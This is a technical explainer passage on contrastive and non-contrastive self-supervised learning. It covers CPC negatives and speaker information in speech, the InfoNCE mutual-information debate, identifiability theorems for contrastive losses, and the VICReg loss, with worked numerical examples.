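CPC also had an early version for text, trained on a large collection of books. An encoder turned each sentence into a vector, and the model used the context to predict up to three following sentences. On tasks such as classifying film reviews, the features did about as well as skip-thought vectors, an older method based on neighbouring sentences. These results are now mostly of historical interest because language models are instead trained to predict the next token, a task somewhat similar to CPC.

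### The choice of negatives

van den Oord and colleagues also varied the source of the negatives, with 12 predicted steps throughout.

| Source of negatives | Includes the current sequence? | Phone accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Several speakers | Yes | 64.6% |
| Several speakers | No | 57.3% |
| Same speaker | Yes | 65.5% |
| Same speaker | No | 64.6% |
| Current sequence only | Yes | 65.2% |

Only one choice of negatives did badly. The paper gives no reason, but a likely inference is that when nearly all the negatives come from other people, the network can reject them by the speaker's voice alone. Learning phones would then do little to reduce the training loss.

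The density ratio shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that a stretch of speech consists only of a speaker v and a phone φ, that the two are independent, and that the context gives separate evidence about each. The ratio is then a product:

r = [p(v|c) / p(v)] · [p(φ|c) / p(φ)].

Suppose there are 251 equally common speakers, the context reveals the voice, and the negatives among the 64 candidates are drawn at random from all speakers. The first factor is then 251 for the right speaker and 0 for everyone else. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of 4.16 nats. Using only the voice lowers it to about 0.17 nats, which remains only because a negative sometimes has the same speaker as the correct candidate. Using the phones as well can therefore lower the loss by at most another 0.17 nats. If all the candidates come from one speaker, the voice no longer helps, and any improvement has to come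 from the phones.

More generally, if the negatives come from another distribution q, the best score becomes p(x|c)/q(x). *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning* (2019) argues on this basis that drawing negatives from the same sequence should lead CPC to learn phonetic content rather than speaker identity. *A comparison of self-supervised speech representations as input features* (2020) likewise says that same-speaker negatives should "normalise out speaker information".

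The evidence supports the first half of this expectation better than the second. In *Vector-quantized neural networks for acoustic unit discovery in the ZeroSpeech 2020 challenge*, van Niekerk, Nortje and Kamper (2020) compared the two kinds of negatives in VQ-CPC. This model adds a learned codebook of 512 codes to CPC, similar to the codebook in the vector-quantised VAE. The paper used an ABX test, which checks whether a recording of "beg", say, lies closer to another speaker's "beg" than to that speaker's "bag". The error rate was 13.4% with same-speaker negatives and 36.2% with mixed ones. The input spectrogram had an error rate of 27.0%, so training with mixed negatives made the phones harder to tell apart than they were in the input. A classifier identified the speaker from the codes 47.4% of the time with same-speaker negatives and 80.3% of the time with mixed ones.

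Removing speaker information took a bottleneck as well as same-speaker negatives. Ordinary CPC, which has no codes, still let the classifier identify the speaker 99.7% of the time when trained with same-speaker negatives. In VQ-CPC, speaker accuracy was 94.9% just before a code replaced the encoder output. Same-speaker negatives take away one reason to encode the voice, but the loss doesn't penalize encoding it. Encoding it may also still help, since a voice affects how each phone sounds and knowing it should make the next vector easier to predict.

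Like speaker identity, batch normalisation, which rescales a network's values by statistics of the whole batch, can make the task too easy. In *Unsupervised pretraining transfers well across languages*, Rivière, Joulin and colleagues (2020) found that it leaked information between past and future windows, so the network could solve the task without good features. With a different normalisation, a more flexible predictor and some smaller changes, phone accuracy rose from 65.5% to 68.9%.

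### Separate subspaces without separate coordinates

The loss permits any mixture of the two factors, but trained networks seem to separate them quite neatly. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023), Liu, Tang and Goldwater examined two CPC models trained with same-speaker negatives. They averaged the vectors for each speaker and for each phone, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which each set of averages varied most.

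In the larger model, which has 512 coordinates, they took the top 20 speaker directions and found the phone direction closest to each. The average similarity was 0.13, where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is parallel. This low value is less striking because random directions in 512 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. By a rough calculation, the closest of 39 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.11.

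As a stronger test, Liu and colleagues projected out all 40 speaker directions. This raised the error in identifying speakers from 0.45% to 82.3%, but the error in identifying phones only from 25.2% to 25.4%. Removing directions learned from one group of speakers also hid the identity of people outside it, though less completely, with a speaker error of 65.5%. So a suitable rotation would put most of the linearly readable speaker information in one block of coordinates and leave the phone information largely intact in the rest. Finding that rotation required speaker labels but no transcripts. The separation was imperfect, because two of the strongest speaker directions, which distinguished male from female voices, also carried some phone information.

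Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) added the comparison with untrained networks in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*. In an untrained CPC model, the leading speaker and phone directions were strongly aligned, so training separates them. Five other speech models, with a different architecture and different training losses, also had nearly orthogonal speaker and phone subspaces. Liu and colleagues found the same in a model that predicts future frames without negatives, so the orthogonality doesn't depend on the contrastive loss. They suggest it may come from the data, because speaker and phone vary independently in speech.

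Within each model, phones were easier to identify in layers where the two subspaces were closer to orthogonal. Over all models and layers, ease of identification correlated more strongly with how evenly the phone averages spread over the available directions (rank correlation 0.94) than with orthogonality (0.54). *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) extends the idea of separate subspaces from kinds of information to positions in time, with one each for the previous, current and next phone.

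### The dispute over mutual information

Lowering the loss raises a lower bound on mutual information, but Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, dispute the simple explanation that CPC works because good features share a lot of information with the future. They start from the fact that invertible transformations leave mutual information unchanged. A code that separates hue from position has exactly as much of it as a code that invertibly scrambles them, so a high value cannot be what makes features useful.

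Tschannen and colleagues tested whether mutual information explains the quality of learned features, using the top and bottom halves of handwritten digit images as pairs. With encoders designed to be invertible, mutual information was at its maximum before training, yet training still improved the features. They also trained an invertible encoder, with the same maximal information, whose features were worse than raw pixels. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half was about 85% accurate.

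They then varied the form of the score. A flexible network that took both vectors as input together gave a tighter bound than a bilinear score like CPC's, as measured by a second estimator, NWJ. (InfoNCE was close to its ceiling in every case.) The flexible network's features were barely better than pixels, while the bilinear score led to the best features. The images and networks were small, but small experiments are enough to provide counterexamples to a general claim.

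Another objection is that the proof of the bound assumes the negatives are drawn independently from the data as a whole. Tschannen and colleagues show that with dependent negatives the estimate can exceed the true mutual information. Same-speaker negatives, which gave CPC its best phone accuracy, break this assumption. If all the candidates are drawn independently from one speaker, the loss bounds only the information that the context adds once the speaker is known.

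*Multi-label Contrastive Predictive Coding* gives more support to the information view. Song and Ermon note that more negatives, which raise the log N ceiling, often lead to better features. They also propose a loss with a higher ceiling, which beat a leading method on 10 of 13 tasks in which a small network learns from a larger one. But more negatives also make the task harder, and a new loss changes the training in other ways, so neither result shows that better estimates caused the improvement.

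Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. They accept that it is a lower bound, but prove that with the best scoring function it approaches a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. With a finite number of candidates N, this divergence is always below the mutual information if the latter is positive, even when log N is at least as large as the mutual information. If the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE can reach at most 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 with 64. The mutual information can't be computed from the learned scores either, because they are determined only up to an unknown constant for each context.

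Their remedy is to include some candidate sets without a positive and train the network to recognise them, which determines the constant. The new loss, InfoNCE-anchor, gave the most accurate estimates overall on benchmarks with Gaussian data, images and text. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) showed that the variance of some rival estimators can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. This helps explain why InfoNCE is still used to estimate mutual information, for instance in *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026), which describes it as low-variance but limited to log N.

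Better estimates did not produce better features. Ryu and colleagues trained a small image network on CIFAR-100, which contains 100 classes of photographs, and a linear classifier on its features reached 65.98% accuracy with InfoNCE and 65.74% with InfoNCE-anchor. They conclude that contrastive features are useful because the network has to express the density ratio through a simple comparison of two vectors, which gives the vectors structure. One dataset and one architecture cannot establish that explanation, but the speech results are consistent with it. Changing the negatives changes the ratio the network learns, and in the speech ablation this changed phone accuracy by up to eight percentage points.

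## When does a contrastive loss recover the true factors?

CPC's loss gives the encoder no reason to keep factors in separate coordinates, because the matrices W_k can undo any invertible linear mixing of its output. Many later contrastive methods leave these matrices out. A single encoder f processes both views, x and x̃, and rescales its outputs to length 1. The score is then

exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ).

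The temperature τ sets how much a change in the dot product changes the score. Most linear mixings now change the dot products and hence the loss, so fewer encoders can be optimal. How the factors differ between the two views determines which encoders are optimal.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what this loss becomes as the number of negatives M grows. After subtracting log M, it approaches the sum of two terms:

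−(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(x̃)] + E log E[exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ)],

where the inner average in the second term runs over random negatives x⁻. The first term measures alignment and is lowest when the two views of every pair have the same vector. The second measures uniformity and is lowest when the outputs spread evenly over the sphere.

For a collapsed encoder, every dot product is 1, so the terms are −1/τ and 1/τ, which sum to 0. By the bound in the previous section, no encoder can bring the sum below −I, where I is the mutual information between the views.

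The two terms conflict when the views of a pair differ in some factors. Perfect alignment requires the encoder to ignore those factors, but encoding them helps spread the outputs. The best compromise leaves the outputs for the two views some distance apart, and that distance depends on how much the factors typically change within a pair, so distances between outputs can reflect distances between factor values. Theoretical work still starts from these two terms, for instance in *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026), which deals with pairs from two modalities.

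### From the loss to a rotation

Zimmermann and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the best encoder recovers the factors up to a rotation. Their theorem assumes the following:

- The generator g is differentiable and injective, so two settings of the factors never produce the same observation.
- The N factors form a vector z of length 1, and the data cover the sphere of such vectors evenly.
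- The partner z̃ of z follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). This is a counterpart of the Gaussian on a sphere, and a larger κ keeps the partner closer to z.
- The negatives are independent draws from the whole dataset, and their number goes to infinity.
- The encoder's output has N coordinates and a fixed length of √(τκ), which is 1 if τ = 1/κ. In practice the encoder can learn this length.
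- The encoder is differentiable, flexible enough to match the true distribution of pairs, and reaches the lowest possible loss.

Factors on a sphere are not independent. Their squares sum to 1, so a large value of one forces the others to be small.

Let h(z) = f(g(z)) be the combined map from factors to representation. The score defines a modelled distribution of partners,

q(z̃|z) = exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ) / C(z), with C(z) = ∫ exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ) dz̃.

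The cross-entropy between the true distribution p(z̃|z) and this model is

−(1/τ) E[h(z)·h(z̃)] + E log C(z).

The first term of the cross-entropy is the alignment term. Because the factors are uniformly distributed on the sphere, the integral C(z) equals the average over random negatives times the area of the sphere, so the second term is the uniformity term plus a constant. With infinitely many negatives, minimising the contrastive loss is therefore the same as minimising the cross-entropy.

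Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal, which an encoder can achieve with h(z) = √(τκ) z. To see what else achieves it, set z̃ = z. Both exponents are then κ, so the normalising constants of p and q must be equal too. They cancel for every other pair, which leaves

h(z)·h(z̃) = τκ z·z̃.

The best encoder thus preserves all dot products up to a constant factor.

The last step is to show that only a rotation does this. Zimmermann and colleagues differentiate both sides, but there is also a shorter argument. Take τκ = 1, and let eᵢ be the vector in which factor i is 1 and all others are 0. The vectors e₁, …, e_N are perpendicular, so h(e₁), …, h(e_N) are perpendicular as well. The component of h(z) along h(eᵢ) is

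h(z)·h(eᵢ) = z·eᵢ = zᵢ.

Adding up the components gives h(z) = Σᵢ zᵢ h(eᵢ) = Qz, where the columns of Q are the vectors h(eᵢ). The encoder has therefore undone the nonlinear generator, except for a rotation or reflection. The output needs at least N coordinates because the N vectors h(eᵢ) are perpendicular.

The loss cannot determine the rotation Q, as with the Gaussian factors discussed earlier, because applying Q to every vector leaves all dot products unchanged, (Qa)·(Qb) = a·b, and leaves the points evenly spread over the sphere.

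### How a different distance fixes the axes

Zimmermann and colleagues also prove results for factors that evenly fill a convex region, such as a box. They replace the dot product with a distance δ, so the score becomes exp(−δ(f(x), f(x̃))/τ), and assume that the density of partners is proportional to exp(−λδ(z, z̃)). The same cross-entropy argument shows that the best encoder preserves δ up to a constant factor. By a 1972 theorem of Mankiewicz, such a map between convex regions is affine, meaning linear plus a constant.

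Which affine maps remain depends on the distance. The L^p distance between a and b is

(Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|^p)^(1/p).

For p = 2, the Lp distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, which every rotation preserves. For any other p ≥ 1, the only linear maps that preserve the Lp distance are those that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs, so the encoder recovers each factor in its own coordinate, up to order, sign and scale.

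Suppose hue changes by 1 and position stays the same. A code rotated by 45 degrees represents this change as (0.71, 0.71). The change's length is still 1 for p = 2, but it is 1.41 for p = 1 and 0.89 for p = 3, so a loss based on the p = 1 or p = 3 distance can detect the rotation.

The information about the axes comes from how the factors change within each pair. With p = 1, the changes follow a Laplace distribution. If its scale is 0.05, a change of 0.1 in hue alone has 2.3 times the density of a change of 0.071 in both hue and position, although the two have the same Euclidean length. A Gaussian would give them the same density. With p = 3, a change spread across several factors is more likely than a change of the same length in one factor. Either distribution identifies the axes, but the theorem requires the loss to use the same distance as the distribution of changes.

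### Simulations with ten factors

To test the theorems, Zimmermann and colleagues passed ten known factors through a random, approximately invertible neural network and trained a second network to encode the result. On the sphere, with all the assumptions met, linear R² was 99.42%. The same encoder trained on the true factors reached 99.71%, and a regression on the raw observations reached 66.98%. R² stayed above 98% in eleven other settings, which changed the distribution of the factors, the distribution of the pairs, or the output space. It dropped sharply when the factors clustered more tightly than the pairs, because a random negative is then as close to an item as the item's own partner.

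Recovering the axes was more fragile. In every row of the following table the true factors evenly fill a box.

| True distribution of pairs | Distribution assumed by the loss | Output space | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Laplace | box | 98.62% |
| Laplace | Laplace | unbounded | 98.57% |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | box | 99.77% |
| Laplace | Gaussian | box | 99.76% |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | unbounded | 58.26% |
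| Laplace | Gaussian | unbounded | 59.67% |
| Gaussian | p = 3 | unbounded | 43.80% |

Gaussian pairs with unbounded outputs gave the MCC of 58% cited earlier, and nothing fixes the axes in that setting. Laplace pairs contain information about the axes, but a Gaussian loss does not use it, and the MCC was no better. Restricting the outputs to a box solved the problem even for Gaussian pairs, which the theorem does not cover, probably because a rotated box does not fit into a box with fixed sides. Using a box requires knowing that each factor has a limited range and that all combinations of values occur.

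### Rendered images and street scenes

For a harder test, Zimmermann and colleagues created 3DIdent, a dataset of 250,000 rendered images of a teapot lit by a spotlight. Ten factors vary: the teapot's position (three coordinates) and rotation (three angles), the spotlight's position, and the hues of the teapot, ground and spotlight. A teapot has no rotational symmetry, so each rotation looks different. To form a pair, the team sampled new factor values near those of one image, then chose the image whose factors were closest to the sampled values. They used a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, as the encoder.

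| Pairs | Output space | Linear R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | box | 96.73% | 98.31% |
| Laplace | box | 96.87% | 98.38% |
| Gaussian | unbounded | 96.43% | 54.94% |
| Gaussian | sphere | 65.74% | 42.44% |
| Crops and colour changes | sphere | 45.51% | 46.34% |

The first three rows use a Gaussian loss and agree with the simulations. MCC can exceed R² because it averages correlations, while R² is on the scale of a squared correlation. The last two rows use the standard loss with outputs of length 1. Ten factors that fill a box do not fit onto a sphere without distortion, and R² fell by about 30 points. It fell further when the pairs came from random crops and colour changes, the usual way of making pairs from photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning approximately inverts the generator. Their image results support this when the loss and output space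 suit the data, but support it much less for the combination most practitioners use.

KITTI Masks contains silhouettes of pedestrians from driving videos, and the two views in each pair are nearby frames, so the differences between them come from real motion. Most factors barely change between frames, with occasional larger changes, which fits a Laplace distribution better than a Gaussian. With frames 0.05 seconds apart on average and unbounded outputs, the MCC was 77.1% for the Laplace loss and 58.3% for the Gaussian one. At 0.15 seconds, the scores were 79.4% and 60.2%. SlowVAE, a variational autoencoder that also models changes with a Laplace distribution, reached 66.1% at 0.05 seconds and 79.6% at 0.15 seconds. This is evidence that natural changes over time can identify axes, although the silhouettes have only three measured factors: horizontal position, vertical position and size.

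### When some factor values are more common than others

Few real factors are evenly distributed. Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, drop this assumption and also allow factors that depend on one another. They describe the pairs by

p(z̃|z) = Q(z̃) exp(−d(z, z̃)) / C(z),

where d is a distance, C(z) again normalises the distribution, and the weight Q makes some partners more common than their distance alone would predict. As in CPC, the best score is the density ratio p(z̃|z)/p(z̃), whose logarithm is

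−d(z, z̃) − [log p(z̃) − log Q(z̃)] − log C(z).

The last term is the same for all candidates, so it cancels in InfoNCE. The term in brackets cancels only if Q is proportional to p, and a distance between outputs cannot represent it. Matthes and colleagues therefore add to the score a small network that learns this term as a function of the candidate.

With this correction, they prove affine recovery for any connected region of factor values, convex or not. They obtain recovery up to order, sign and scale if

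d(z, z̃) = Σᵢ (|zᵢ − z̃ᵢ|/σᵢ)^β,

for any positive β other than 2. The σᵢ may differ between factors, and an encoder with unbounded outputs can absorb these differences by stretching or shrinking its coordinates. The proofs also cover three other contrastive losses. Affine recovery is possible without a contrastive loss as well. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) derives it for a method that maximises the correlation between two views, using an argument in which whitening, which makes the outputs uncorrelated and equally variable, replaces the contrast with negatives.

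The proof relies on the correction, but in experiments it often made little difference. In one simulation with ten correlated factors and a checkerboard-shaped Q, InfoNCE reached an MCC of 99.87% with the extra network and 99.82% without it. On KITTI Masks, the correction raised the Gaussian loss's MCC from 58.3% to 68.1% at the shorter interval, but hardly changed the Laplace loss's MCC. When the region of factor values consisted of separate pieces, which the theorem excludes, InfoNCE's MCC was 99.66% for β = 1 but only 82.26% for β = 5.

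All four losses became less accurate as the number of factors grew and when the two views were too similar. In a box with sides of length 1, the distance d ranges from 0 to n/σ^β for n factors. With ten factors and σ = 0.05, its maximum is 200 for β = 1 and 80,000 for β = 3. At such distances exp(−d) is practically zero, so most negatives have almost no influence on training.

### Factors that change by unequal amounts

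On a sphere the encoder cannot stretch individual coordinates freely, so unequal changes are a problem there. They are also common in practice. A small random crop changes an object's apparent position drastically and blurring changes its sharpness moderately, while neither is supposed to change what the object is. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, model this by giving each factor a weight Λᵢ, which is larger for factors that change less within a pair:

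p(z̃|z) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ Λᵢ (z̃ᵢ − zᵢ)²).

Their loss, AnInfoNCE (for anisotropic InfoNCE), learns a corresponding weight Λ̂ᵢ for each output coordinate. With the weighted distance

D(a, b) = Σᵢ Λ̂ᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²,

the loss is

L = −E log[ e^(−D(f(x̃), f(x))) / (e^(−D(f(x̃), f(x))) + Σⱼ e^(−D(f(xⱼ⁻), f(x)))) ].

With equal weights, the weighted loss reduces to the ordinary loss on the sphere. With unequal weights, it can distinguish a rotated code from the true one. Suppose hue has weight 5 and position has weight 25. A change of 0.1 in hue adds 5 · 0.1² = 0.05 to the distance. A code rotated by 45 degrees spreads the change over both coordinates, and the same weights give 5 · 0.005 + 25 · 0.005 = 0.15. Rusak and colleagues prove that a rotation can still mix only factors with equal weights, so if all the weights differ, each factor has its own coordinate.

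The theorem extends to negatives that resemble the item whose partner the network has to find. If the negatives cluster around that item with weights Λ⁻ and the partners with weights Λ⁺, the network learns the difference Λ⁺ − Λ⁻. If a factor varies as little among the negatives as among the partners, its difference is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. CPC's same-speaker negatives resemble this case, because the speaker's voice is the same in every candidate.

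Rusak and colleagues simulated ten factors, fixing the weight of five at 5 and varying the weight of the other five. AnInfoNCE recovered all ten with a high linear R² over a wide range of weights, while ordinary InfoNCE had an R² near zero for the five factors that changed more. They then gave ten known factors weights spread evenly from 5 to 50 and used a trained decoder to turn the factors into images of handwritten digits. Linear R² was 99.7% for AnInfoNCE and 77.4% for InfoNCE. The learned weights were also close to the true ones, except for very large values. These scores measure linear recovery and don't test the stronger claim that each factor has its own coordinate.

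The true factors in photographs are unknown, so the team instead measured how well linear classifiers could use the representation to predict an image's class and to detect changes such as altered brightness or hue. Guessing would give 50% on the second measure.

| Dataset | Loss | Class accuracy | Detection of image changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
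| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |

AnInfoNCE kept more information about the factors that the augmentations change, but class accuracy fell by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on ImageNet. The table covers features taken before the projector, an extra network that researchers usually discard after training. The theorem applies to the projector's output, where ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.7% to 26.7%.

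Rusak and colleagues trace the loss of accuracy to the way augmentations change the factors. They tested AnInfoNCE and InfoNCE on a variant of 3DIdent with seven kinds of object. When they made pairs by changing the true factors directly, classification of the objects was perfect with both losses, and a nonlinear regression recovered the factors with an R² of 0.94 for AnInfoNCE and 0.24 for InfoNCE. With the usual mixture of augmentations, AnInfoNCE still had the higher R² (0.65 against 0.51), but its classification accuracy fell to 84% while InfoNCE's stayed at 100%. With a single augmentation, such as colour changes, AnInfoNCE did better on both measures.

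One explanation is that combined augmentations do not produce changes that follow the assumed distribution. When the team mapped augmented digit images back to factor values, the pairs did not follow a Gaussian distribution and sometimes formed two separate clusters. Using only one augmentation does not solve the problem for photographs, because training with colour changes alone reduced classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 48.6%.

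### Pairs that cover too little

The rotation theorem also relies on von Mises–Fisher partners being able to lie anywhere on the sphere, even if distant partners are rare. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) call a general version of this requirement the diversity condition. For almost every item, the partner must have some chance of falling in any region the data occupy. Recolouring a photograph violates the condition because it never changes the object's position.

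To study such cases, they split the factors into a part u that stays fixed within each pair and a part v that changes. They then prove that no rotation minimises the standard loss. Consider an encoder that shrinks the changing part slightly and restores the length to 1:

h(u, v) = (u, λv) / |(u, λv)|, with λ just below 1.

Since the two views share u, the dot product of their outputs is

(|u|² + λ² v·ṽ) / (|u|² + λ²|v|²).

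Suppose |u|² and |v|² are both 0.5 and v·ṽ is 0.25. The dot product is 0.75 for λ = 1 and about 0.776 for λ = 0.9, so alignment improves. For λ just below 1, uniformity worsens by much less than alignment improves, because the uniformity term has zero slope at λ = 1. The distorted code therefore has a lower loss than the true factors or any rotation of them, so a more flexible network cannot fix the problem.

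The theorem is about recovering all the factors together. The fixed part can still be recovered as a block under other assumptions, as *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) summarises.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues propose drawing the negatives only from items with the same u. Rotations then become optimal, but so do other codes, such as one that rotates v by a different angle for each value of u. The correction also requires knowing which items share u. Other augmented versions of the same image can serve as these items, but the team presents the corrected loss mainly as a theoretical tool.

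They tested these results with factors on a sphere in three dimensions and five generators. When partners could lie anywhere, a general-purpose network reached a linear R² of at least 0.99 for every generator. The following table shows what happened when one of the three coordinates stayed fixed within each pair.

| Generator | Standard loss | Corrected loss | Standard loss, encoder modelled on the generator's inverse |
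|---|---|---|---|
| None (the input is z itself) | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Random neural network | 0.13 | 0.60 | not tested |
| Piecewise rotations | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The first row is the most striking because the network received the true factors as input, yet a linear regression could barely recover them from the code it learned. A low linear R² can occur even when the information is still there, since the encoder may have kept the fixed coordinate in a strongly curved form. The corrected loss scored close to 0.67, which is what an encoder would get for recovering only the two changing coordinates.

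The last column shows that architecture can make up for limited pairs, but the design of these encoders already contained much of the structure they had to recover. An experiment on CIFAR-10 compared three more realistic architectures, each with about 11 million parameters: a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a plain network with no design features specific to images. The convolutional network classified images best and the plain network worst under all three sets of augmentations, and the gap between them was wider without cropping. This is consistent with the idea that architecture matters more when pairs are less varied. The evidence about the factors is only indirect, because an encoder can discard many of them and still allow high class accuracy.

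## How does VICReg work, and do its features become independent?

Contrastive losses rely on negatives to prevent collapse. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) instead places two conditions on each batch, the set of items that the network processes in one training step. Every coordinate must vary across the batch, and no two coordinates may be correlated.

VICReg's encoder is a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that maps each view of an image to a representation with 2,048 coordinates. A second network, the expander, turns the representation into an embedding with 8,192 coordinates. The loss depends only on the embeddings, and researchers discard the expander after training.

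### The three terms, worked by hand

Let Z contain the embeddings z₁, …, zₙ of one view of n images, and Z′ those of the other view. Each embedding has d coordinates. The invariance term is the average squared distance between the two views of an image:

s(Z, Z′) = (1/n) Σᵢ |zᵢ − z′ᵢ|².

The variance term penalises each coordinate whose standard deviation across the batch is below 1:

v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − Sⱼ), with Sⱼ = √(Var(coordinate j) + 0.0001).

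The covariance term adds up the squared covariances C_jk between different coordinates:

c(Z) = (1/d) Σ_{j≠k} C_jk².

With the default weights, the whole loss is

25 s(Z, Z′) + 25 [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + [c(Z) + c(Z′)].

Take a batch of four images with two-dimensional embeddings.

| Image | First view | Second view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| 3 | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
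| 4 | (−2, −0.5) | (−2, −0.5) |

The views differ only for images 2 and 3, by a distance of 1 each, so s = (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

Both coordinates have mean 0. Dividing by n − 1 = 3 gives the first a variance of (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67 and a standard deviation of 1.63, which is above 1 and so adds no penalty. The second has variance 1/3 and standard deviation 0.58, which is 0.42 below 1. So v = ½(0 + 0.42) = 0.21 in each view.

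The covariance of the two coordinates is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67 in each view. It appears twice in the covariance matrix, so c = ½(0.67² + 0.67²) = 0.44. The loss is 12.5 + 10.6 + 0.9 = 24.0.

The maximum with 0 makes the variance term a hinge, so its gradient is zero once a coordinate varies enough. Bardes and colleagues apply the hinge to the standard deviation because the gradient of the variance is too small near collapse. If a coordinate takes the values a and −a, its variance is proportional to a², whose slope approaches 0 as a approaches 0. The standard deviation is proportional to a, so its slope stays constant.

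Accuracy stayed between 68.1% and 68.6% when invariance and variance had an equal weight of 5, 10, 25 or 50 and covariance had a weight of 1. Setting all three weights to 1 caused collapse, and so did giving invariance and variance very different weights.

### What each term contributes

To measure each term's contribution, Bardes and colleagues trained the network for 100 passes through the ImageNet photographs, then fitted a linear classifier to the frozen representation.

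| Terms in the loss | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Invariance | collapse |
| Invariance and covariance | collapse |
| Invariance and variance | 57.5% |
| Invariance, variance and covariance | 68.6% |

The variance term prevents collapse but allows every coordinate to repeat the same quantity. The covariance term removes that redundancy, though it cannot prevent collapse on its own because constant coordinates have zero covariance.

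After 1,000 epochs VICReg reached 73.2%, compared with 76.5% for the same network trained with labels and 69.3% for SimCLR, a standard method that applies InfoNCE to two augmented views. That was competitive in 2021. Researchers have since moved to larger networks, mostly vision transformers. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) reported 79% for one of these, trained with a successor to VICReg's loss. DINOv2 and DINOv3, the leading general-purpose image encoders in its comparisons, belong to a different family, in which a network learns to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself. With one labelled example per class on Galaxy10, a dataset of galaxy images, LeJEPA networks trained on those images scored 28.7% and 31.1%. Small DINOv2 and DINOv3 models trained on ordinary photographs scored 27.7% and 30.2%.

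VICReg's accuracy also depends on the width of the expander. It rose from 55.9% with 256 units per layer to 68.6% with 8,192, then levelled off. Bardes and colleagues give the expander two roles. It can discard information that differs between the two views, so that the encoder does not have to. It also transforms the representation nonlinearly, so that decorrelating its output might reduce other statistical dependencies in the representation as well as correlations.

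### Uncorrelated coordinates can still be dependent

Let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The covariance of x and x² is

E[x³] − E[x]·E[x²] = 0 − 0 · ⅔ = 0,

although x determines x² completely. A code with these two coordinates, rescaled to variance 1, would satisfy both of VICReg's conditions on a batch.

A rotation can also leave the loss unchanged. Suppose four embeddings lie at the corners of a square, (±0.87, ±0.87), and both views of each image have the same embedding. Each coordinate has variance 1, the covariance is 0, and the total loss is 0. Rotating the square by 45 degrees moves the corners to (±1.22, 0) and (0, ±1.22), but the variances, covariance and loss stay the same. The coordinates were independent before the rotation but are dependent after it, because each is now zero exactly when the other is not.

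The same holds for any embedding whose covariance matrix is the identity. For a rotation Q,

Cov(Qz) = Q I Qᵀ = I and |Qz − Qz′| = |z − z′|,

so all three terms keep their values. The loss alone therefore cannot choose axes. If some coordinates vary more than others, a rotation can make them correlated, which the loss penalises. But this only favours the directions of largest and smallest variance, which need not correspond to factors.

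The loss constrains the representation that researchers use even less. Applying any invertible linear map to the representation leaves the loss unchanged if the expander's first layer undoes the map, much as the matrices W_k do in CPC. This argument fails if the expander's weights are fixed.

### How a random expander reduces dependence

Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations*, study expanders with fixed random weights. They measure dependence by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For two coordinates observed on N items, let K₁ be the N-by-N matrix of similarities between items on the first coordinate, and K₂ the same for the second. Then

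HSIC = Tr(K₁HK₂H) / (N − 1)²,

where the matrix H subtracts averages. HSIC is large when items that are similar on one coordinate also tend to be similar on the other. With a suitable similarity function, such as a Gaussian of the distance, its value for the full distribution is zero only if the coordinates are independent.

The connection with VICReg is easiest to see for an expander that applies the same functions g₁, …, g_L to each coordinate separately. The sum of squared covariances between the outputs for xᵢ and those for xⱼ is

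Σ_{a,b} Cov(g_a(xᵢ), g_b(xⱼ))² = HSIC(xᵢ, xⱼ),

with similarity function k(x, x′) = Σ_a g_a(x) g_a(x′). If the only function is g(x) = x, this is just the squared covariance. With many different nonlinear functions, it can detect other forms of dependence.

For example, max(0, t), the nonlinearity in most expanders, turns x and x² from earlier into 0, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 1 as x runs through −1, 0 and 1. These outputs have covariance ⅓ − ⅓ · ⅔ = 1/9, so decorrelating the expander's output penalises the dependence between x and x², even though their own covariance is zero.

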